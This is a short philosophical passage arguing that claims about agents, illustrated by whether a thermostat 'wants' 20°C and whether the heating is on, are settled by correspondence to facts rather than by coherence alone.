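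To be true, claims about agents must correspond to the facts. Suppose Carol says that the thermostat wants 20°C, that it is calling for heat, that the wire to the boiler is intact and that the heating is on. Dan agrees about the thermostat but says that a mouse has chewed through the wire and the heating is off. Both accounts are coherent, so to choose between them someone has to check whether the radiator is warm.

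A coherence theorist could include "the radiator is cold" in the specified set of propositions, and Carol's account would then fail to cohere with it. But the theorist needs a reason to include that report and not its opposite. If the reason is that the radiator is cold, the theory relies on correspondence after all. If the reason is only that people accept the report, then a mistake shared by everyone would make it true that the heating was off.

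For the correspondence, it is enough that Ann's definition says what a system must do to count as wanting something, and that the thermostat does it. The word "wants" need not match some small desire inside the thermostat. McFadzean could not accept that kind of match anyway, because *The Nature of Beliefs* puts only causes at the level of the world and no beliefs in the agent. Ann chose the definition, but whether the thermostat meets it depends on the strip, the switch and the wire.
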